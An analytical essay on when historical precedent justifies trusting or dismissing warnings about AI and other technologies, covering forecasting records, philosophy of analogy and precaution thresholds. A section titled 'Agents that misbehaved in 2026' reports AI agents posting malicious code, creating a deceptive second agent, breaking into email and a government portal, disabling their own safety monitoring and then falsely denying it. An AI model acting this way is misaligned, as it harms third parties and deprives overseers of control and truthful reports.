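Some researchers draw lessons for governing AI from the history of nuclear weapons, the comparison that Adam Tooze distrusts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Both technologies have peaceful and military uses and could cause harm on a global scale. But AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it is hard to monitor. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments that the danger is real.

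Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, and sometimes because of them. For example, a computer program is harder for inspectors to find than uranium. This is a good reason not to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it has led several researchers to propose monitoring the advanced chips that AI needs. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve an American lead, so a rival is likely to reject an AI treaty that looks similar.

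The philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project bears directly on Christiano's fourth step. Ord found that Soviet spies had defeated the project's security, and he concluded that a leading AI team could not count on keeping its methods secret while it paused to make them safe. Christiano has the same worry, and AI companies today are probably easier to spy on than an isolated wartime army laboratory.

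None of this shows how likely an AI catastrophe is. The nuclear age is a single case, as some of the works Hatz reviewed point out, and its good outcome so far may owe a lot to luck. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The review is a useful guide to the lessons people have drawn, but a poor test of whether the analogy is sound, because researchers who found the analogy useless had little reason to write such a paper.

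### How good the forecasts have been

The largest comparison of forecasts about these dangers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 80 experts on particular risks. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 per cent.

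Nobody can score those answers yet, but participants also predicted how well AI would do on several tests by 2025. The institute published the scores in September 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9% | 21% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7% | 25% |
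| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20% | 44% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2% | 9% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. But the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected, so the experts' smaller error doesn't show that their extinction forecasts are also more accurate.

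Benjamin Todd, a writer who had expected fast progress, reached a similar result in October 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had come closer, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters had expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it passed $100 billion in July.

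The revenue figure matters for Kapoor and colleagues' argument because it measures what customers pay, not just what AI can do. It suggests that adoption has been faster than many people expected, although buying an AI service is easier than reorganising a hospital around it. Other predictions have overestimated the speed of change. Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he now thinks he was out by a factor of about three. He was too quick to assume that a machine able to read scans would soon take over the job.

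These records show that most people expected progress to be slower than it was, which makes the first of Christiano's steps more plausible. They do not show that AI is dangerous or that correction works. Suppose someone gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a 5 per cent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 0.5 per cent. If fast progress persuades that person to raise the first figure to 60 per cent, the total rises to 3 per cent. The 5 per cent might also need to rise, because people would have less time to prepare, but forecasts of test scores cannot show whether it should have started at 0.5 or 50 per cent.

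Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, notes that Christiano might have described much the same danger in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano has not invented a new theory to fit recent events, but a theory that stays the same for ten years while AI's abilities change so much may be one that few observations could contradict.

Some evidence also counts against the first step. Kapoor and colleagues describe tests in which AI agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and those with answers a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could already run a research laboratory alone. It is less reassuring about improvements to AI itself, because engineers can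 often measure whether a new training method works, so much of that research is the kind of task AI does well. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is the right way to find out whether the gap is closing.

### Agents that misbehaved in 2026

Christiano's main example in Toronto came from a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Field reports his account that an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, to complete a challenge, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to Christiano, when the software's maintainers got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

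This case is evidence of danger because it shows that an AI system can deceive and pressure people without being instructed to. It supports the claim that systems can act and conceal what they do, and it counts against Andreessen's point that a machine has no reason to do harm because it is not alive. But the agent was trying to finish its task, and nothing in the account suggests that it sought power for its own sake. There was also some correction, since people found out what it had done.

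OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most were from May or June. In one June case, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

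The 19 cases show that AI can behave dangerously and that people can correct it. OpenAI detected the behaviour and reported it publicly, so outsiders could then demand changes. But correction was slow in the Medicare case, and three months is a long time if Christiano is right about how quickly AI could improve.

The number of cases is also hard to interpret. If OpenAI catches 90 per cent of such incidents, the 19 known cases imply that it missed about two, but if it catches only half, it missed about 19. A rise in the published total could mean that agents are behaving worse, that monitoring has improved, or that more people are using agents.

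Two further cases are more worrying because they involved the monitoring itself. OpenAI said on 20 October that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The company thought the cause might be harmless persistence at a task but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. People caught these agents, so some correction worked. But LeCun's process of repeated improvement depends on seeing failures, and these failures made later ones harder to see.

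### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

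The barriers around a powerful model had failed, which is part of what Christiano fears. OpenAI then paused, found a remedy and resumed, as an airline might after grounding its aircraft. We will learn whether the remedy works only if somebody tests it against more capable models, and outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's own account.

Anthropic's pause was different because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new leading models until its filters against misuse improve.

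This delay in training is evidence that correction is working, and a counterexample to the view that no company would ever slow down by choice while its rivals continue. It is little evidence of how dangerous the models are. The delay is also small compared with what Christiano wants. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, probably including much of the work on algorithms that he thinks companies should stop. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days.

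A short pause can be enough when engineers know what to fix, such as an open internet connection. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, companies would have to pause until they found a method, and nobody knows how long that would take.

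## What decides between the two arguments

Yann LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe, and Paul Christiano doubts that people would get a second attempt. They disagree about whether a process that worked before will work again. Most of the older cases involved the same disagreement, so they can help show what makes a precedent trustworthy.

### What connects a past case to a new one

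John Venn's English patient with tuberculosis could look up two correct rates that led to opposite advice. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argued that this problem arises for every account of probability that can guide a decision, and not only, as some philosophers thought, for those that define probability as a frequency. On his view, a probability always depends on what one takes as given. A warning may have one chance of being true given that it came from ordinary research and another given that it predicts the end of civilisation, and neither is the one real probability. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what an AI takeover would be.

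A base rate alone therefore cannot settle whether it applies to the next case. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton (2003) argues that facts about the subject, rather than the form of an inference, justify it. If some samples of the metal bismuth melt at 271°C, we can safely infer that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. If some samples of wax melt at 91°C, an inference of the same form is unsafe, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

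Someone who expected horse numbers to keep rising because they had risen for sixty years was treating that trend as fixed, like a physical property of bismuth. Once engineers built a machine that could do nearly all of the horses' work, the past rise was no longer a good reason to expect further growth.

*The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's theory, objects that the main disputes about this kind of reasoning concern standards and aims, not facts. The 1925 conference on leaded petrol partly supports this objection. Robert Kehoe and the doctor who had treated the poisoned workers heard much the same evidence, but Kehoe demanded proof of harm while the doctor demanded proof of safety. Facts about the subject can show how likely a harm is, but people also need a rule for deciding what likelihood is unacceptable.

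Norton's advice also seems circular. To know that mirror bacteria resemble *E. coli* K-12 in the ways that matter, biologists would apparently already need to know how mirror bacteria behave, and then they would not need the comparison. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

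Steel's solution is to compare two cases only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds that causes cancer in rats. Researchers had not found that it did so in mice, and nobody could ethically feed it to people to learn which animal they resemble, so researchers compared how each species breaks the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and people did not, so the rat was the better guide to people. But for saccharin, the rat was a poor guide.

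Steel also criticises assuming that two cases are alike until somebody shows a difference. Under that rule, the argument is easiest to make when people know least, because they don't know of any differences. Defenders of leaded petrol had this advantage in the 1920s.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, largely agrees with Steel but points out that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. Horse numbers would have risen in the nineteenth century whether carriers would always need horses or just lacked the right machine.

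A new technology can also change the system that made the old pattern reliable. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, rich and poor villagers both gained. But farmers had to harvest quickly to plant again, so landowners rented combine harvesters, and the villagers who had lived by harvesting earned less. Someone who had understood the village perfectly before the project could still have made a wrong forecast. AI could have a similar effect on employment if it takes over the office jobs that once absorbed displaced workers like the telephone operators.

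In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May turned such cautions into a routine for officials. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes May's version. The official writes the comparison at the top of a page, lists similarities in one column and differences in the other, and consults a historian if either column has fewer than three entries. One of the manifesto's authors compared the United States and China with the European powers of 1914 and found seven of each. He concluded that war was more likely than he had thought, but still unlikely.

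*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes two more of Neustadt and May's steps. Officials separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and then ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Neustadt and May named this question after Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised on swine flu vaccination in 1976.

The similarities and differences still need to be weighed. Norton's later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, discusses a condition from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who held that an analogy is weak if the differences tend to prevent the expected outcome. A single difference of this kind can therefore outweigh many similarities.

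### Six features compared

These ideas suggest six questions about any argument from precedent. In the table, "yes" under a feature always favours the precedent.

- Mechanism: is the adaptation mechanism known, and does it still operate?
- Size: do the past cases include harms as large as the one feared?
- Early signs: does the harm show early enough for people to reverse it?
- Speed: can people adapt faster than the harm spreads?
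- Unaided: did the earlier good outcome happen without anyone heeding a warning?
- Fair sample: did people choose the past cases fairly?

| Past record and new case | Did the precedent hold? | Mechanism | Size | Early signs | Speed | Unaided | Fair sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinners found other work, so handloom weavers would | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Earlier machines led to new jobs, so dial telephones would | Yes, for the next generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
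| Canals and railways needed horses, so farms with tractors would | No | Only until the 1920s | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaded petrol did no visible harm to the public in two years, so it was safe | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| CFCs had seemed harmless for forty years, so they were safe | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programmers had coped with earlier faults, so the year 2000 bug would not end civilisation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
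| Laboratories had handled K-12 for decades, so adding genes would not start an epidemic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Defences had limited earlier weapons, so they would limit the atomic bomb | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Earlier machines led to new jobs, so AI will | Undecided | Disputed | No | Mostly | Disputed | Partly | Mostly |
| Engineers made aircraft safe, so they will make AI safe | Undecided | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
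| Recombinant DNA proved safe, so mirror bacteria would | Undecided | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No |

The entries are judgements, and a reasonable person could dispute some of them.

### Which features separate the cases

The only feature that matches the outcome in all eight settled cases is whether people could point to a mechanism that limited the harm and was still working. The precedent held where they could, and failed where the mechanism had stopped working, as when weavers could not move into spinning, or where nobody had found one, as with leaded petrol. The answer can change over time, as it did for farm horses between 1915 and the late 1920s, so anyone who relies on a mechanism has to keep checking that it still works.

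Speed fits seven of the eight cases. The exception is the ozone layer, where governments acted quickly enough to prevent most of the harm, but only after they stopped treating the safe record of CFCs as proof of their safety.

The other four features do not separate the cases where precedent held from those where it failed, although each affects how much weight a precedent deserves. Nobody had seen a computer fault end a civilisation or a modified laboratory bacterium start an epidemic, so the past record alone could not rule out either. Both precedents still held, and people had better reasons than the record to expect this, because they could test the computers and the bacteria.

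Even a fair sample of past cases can mislead. The counts of American horses were not limited to favourable cases, and CFCs had been harmless in people's kitchens. An unfair sample can mislead people who warn as well as people who reassure, as one did in the British forecast of air raid deaths.

If the earlier good outcome depended on heeding a warning, people should repeat what they did then. The date repairs that programmers made before 2000 are a good reason to expect them to cope with the 2038 date limit, but don't justify ignoring it.

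Early signs of harm mainly affect how serious a mistake becomes. People wrongly reassured both the weavers and the motorists who bought leaded petrol. Parliament could have helped the weavers in any year after their wages began to fall, but by the time Herbert Needleman measured the effect of lead on children's intelligence, much of the damage was permanent.

Novelty doesn't separate the cases. Dial telephones and tractors were both new, but young women found other jobs after dial telephones arrived, while horses found no other work after tractors did. Allan Mazur found that publicity is no better a guide.

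### The undecided rows

People on both sides could agree about several entries in the undecided rows. No past case includes an AI takeover or a mirror organism living in the wild. Aircraft became safe because investigators and airlines acted on what they learned, so that record doesn't support ignoring warnings about AI. The two sides disagree about the mechanism, early signs and speed.

LeCun would probably answer yes for the mechanism. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would answer yes for speed, because organisations take years to change how they work. Christiano would answer no to both if companies continue on their present course, because he fears that AI will improve too quickly for people to regain control. The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI changed its barriers after one failure, but other agents had weakened the company's monitoring.

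The main dispute about jobs is whether spending on human work will grow quickly enough to offset the work AI takes over. A mistake about jobs would be easier to correct than an AI takeover, because unemployment appears in monthly statistics and governments can support people who lose their jobs.

The two sides sometimes swap arguments, so that sceptics say this time is different and people who are worried cite precedent. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson answers sceptics who, by his account, think extinction caused by AI would be so unlike any earlier event that history is no guide. He divides the danger into three steps and cites a precedent for each. AI already surpasses people at narrow tasks such as chess. AI systems and corporations often pursue goals that the people behind them did not want. Other species have died out at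 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate since people came to dominate the Earth. Tokson proposes estimating a probability for each step and multiplying them.

The first two records are fairly good evidence, because companies are still building AI by similar methods. The record of extinctions is weaker evidence. People displaced other species by hunting them and taking their land, and those species had not designed people and could not switch them off. Tokson shows that history is relevant to each step, but anyone who multiplies the steps' probabilities still has to judge whether such differences would prevent the outcome.

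For mirror bacteria, Andrew Ellington would lean towards "yes" on the question about the mechanism, because he expects natural bacteria to outcompete them. Kate Adamala and her colleagues fear the answer is "no", because immune systems and predators might not stop them. The answers about early signs and speed largely depend on this one, because a leak would matter little if the bacteria died out by themselves. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested safe experiments with mirror molecules. These experiments fit Steel's method because they would test one of the stages most likely to differ.

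### Hindsight, few cases and convenient differences

Anyone who knows how eight cases ended can find features that fit them. Answers chosen by coin toss would match all eight outcomes once in 256 attempts on average. Trying a hundred such features would give about a one in three chance of finding a perfect match (1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰). Knowing the outcome also influences the answers. Nobody in 1920 could have known that doctors would hire stenographers, so the "yes" for telephones depends partly on hindsight.

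*The Material Theory of Induction* gives an example of how hard this problem is. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, so they inferred that light waves needed a medium too. The analogy looks weak only to people who know the later physics, so advice to beware of weak analogies would not have helped anyone at the time.

The best reply is that some people checked the mechanism before they knew the answer. Eleven years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone hole, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what would remove CFCs from the air. Bernard Brodie explained in 1946 why stopping most of an attack would no longer protect a city. The specialists at Falmouth worked out in 1977 what K-12 would need to cause an epidemic, before most of the experiments that proved them right. Wassily Leontief, the main counterexample, also identified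 a change in the mechanism, but his forecast for the following decades was wrong. Three successes and a failure are modest evidence, especially as people tend to remember forecasters who were right.

Eight cases are also too few to show how often a feature works, and they were chosen to include successes and failures on both sides. But one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The horse case refutes the claim that a long, complete record makes a forecast safe, and the recombinant DNA case refutes the claim that scientists who warn against their own research must be right. All eight cases fit the claim that the mechanism matters most, but another case could count against it.

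People can always find a difference between two cases, as investors do before financial crises, and they can always find a likeness. Hesse's condition limits both, because a difference matters only if it would stop the earlier mechanism from working, and a likeness only if it helps the mechanism work. Telephone exchanges differed from looms in many ways, but none of the differences stopped employers from hiring young women as typists. Russell Alexander's question is a further check. Those who say that AI has broken the mechanism and those who say that it has not should both state in advance what evidence would show they are wrong.

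### How strong a precedent must be

A sound precedent still leaves some chance that the new warning is true. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would fully prevent a harm that costs *L*. If the probability of the harm is *p*, the precaution saves *p* × *L* on average. It is therefore worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If the precaution costs $1 billion and the harm would cost $100 billion, the precaution is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. A person who thinks the warning is 95 per cent likely to be false can still have good reason to pay for the precaution.

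Getting below that threshold by counting alone would take a long record. Under Laplace's rule, it takes 98 false alarms and no true warning to bring the chance that the next warning is true down to 1 per cent (1 ÷ 100). If the record also includes one true warning, it takes 197 false alarms. Mazur's sample, in which most of the warnings were true, falls far short of either record.

The rule starts from even odds, which favours the warning. The other common starting assumption halves the estimate, so it would require 49 false alarms to reach 1 per cent. Someone who starts at 5 per cent, as if 18 false alarms had already occurred, would need another 80. Someone with good reason to start below 1 per cent would not need the record.

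The false alarms must also be comparable to the new warning. A sceptic could easily reach 98 by counting religious prophecies of the end of the world, but would then have to explain why a prophecy resembles a warning from immunologists. If 98 safe experiments all used K-12, they would be weak evidence about other organisms, because they would mostly confirm the same fact about K-12.

One good test of the mechanism can lower the probability that a warning is true more than a long list of false alarms can. Suppose someone gives a warning a 10 per cent chance of being true, and then a test that had a 95 per cent chance of revealing the danger, if it existed, finds nothing. The probability falls to about 0.6 per cent (0.005 ÷ 0.905). Under Laplace's rule, it would take about 170 further false alarms to lower it as much. The polyoma experiment was a test of this kind for one of the fears about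 recombinant DNA, although nobody can say exactly how likely it was to reveal the danger.

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can sometimes wait and act later. Suppose the harm in the example appeared early, cost $4 billion before anyone noticed, and stopped once people paid $1 billion for the precaution. If the warning were true, waiting would cost $5 billion instead of $100 billion. The threshold for acting at once would rise from 1 to 20 per cent, and three false alarms would be enough to lower the warning's probability to that level. A modest precedent can therefore justify waiting when people can undo the harm, but even a much longer record may be too weak if the harm is irreversible.

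### Precautions that fail or do harm

Few precautions work perfectly. If a precaution prevents a fraction *e* of the expected harm, the threshold rises to *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*). In the example, a precaution that prevents half the harm is worth taking only if the probability is above 2 per cent.

People can reject a precaution without rejecting the warning behind it. Someone could consider Anthropic's training delay too short to matter and still take Christiano's warning seriously.

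Precautions can also cause harm, as the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did. Cass Sunstein therefore argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that taking precautions against every risk would rule out every option. He objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires anyone whose activity creates a risk to prove that the activity is safe. Scientists, officials and campaigners endorsed that version at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin.

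Sunstein thinks people overlook these risks partly because they mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. People therefore notice a patient harmed by a new drug more than one who dies waiting for it. They also tend to assume that nature is harmless, and they look at one danger at a time without considering how a rule affects the rest of the system.

This is a convincing objection to demanding proof of safety. It does not defeat the threshold, which weighs the costs of acting against the costs of waiting, as long as the calculation includes the harm that the precaution does. If *D* is the expected cost of that harm, including benefits that people would lose, the precaution is worth taking when

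*p* > (*C* + *D*) ÷ (*e* × *L*).

The table applies this to the same example, with a $1 billion precaution and a $100 billion harm.

| Precaution | Threshold | False alarms needed under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents all the harm | 1% | 98 |
| Prevents half the harm | 2% | 48 |
| Prevents half the harm and does $0.5 billion of harm itself | 3% | 32 |
| Prevents a tenth of the harm | 10% | 8 |

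Sunstein's criticism matters more for some precautions than for others. A ban on creating mirror bacteria would probably do little harm. A long pause in AI development could delay new drugs, and if only some companies paused, a less careful one could take the lead.

### Tiny and unknown probabilities

Another worry is that a large enough *L* could justify any precaution. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. An $80 billion precaution would then be worth taking if it eliminated a one in a million chance of extinction. Counting future generations would lower the required probability much further. Anyone with a frightening story could demand the money, because nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

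A thousand such precautions would cost $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year, so people have to choose the ones that prevent the most harm for their cost. When the probabilities are this small, people also often cannot tell whether a precaution would lower the risk of extinction or raise it, perhaps by delaying a technology that would stop a pandemic. It is reasonable to ask for a mechanism with at least some tested steps before treating a story as a risk. The warning about mirror bacteria partly meets this condition because of the experiments on mirror proteins.

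The worry also applies less to the main warnings about AI. Christiano's estimate of about 10 per cent for the next year is not tiny. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction by AI this century is thousands of times higher than one in a million. People who accept either estimate should mostly argue about which precautions would work and what harm they would do.

A different objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the problem is worse for the most advanced AI because nobody can list all the possible outcomes, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. It recommends inventing detailed disaster scenarios and then estimating their losses and probabilities. This may reveal dangers people had missed,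 but the resulting numbers would still depend heavily on judgement.

When people cannot assign probabilities, they may use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses this rule, and Tokson recommends it for AI. The rule ignores everything except the worst case, including large benefits, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use it only when the disaster is realistic and people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Mirror bacteria nearly meet these conditions. AI fits them less well because many people care a great deal about what it could provide.

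People can sometimes decide without an exact probability. If the threshold is 1 per cent and they know only that the probability is between 2 and 20 per cent, they should take the precaution. But the concerned experts and the sceptics who spent months discussing AI still ended with median estimates on opposite sides of that threshold. They would probably learn more by testing whether people can detect and correct a misbehaving AI system than by collecting more past false alarms.
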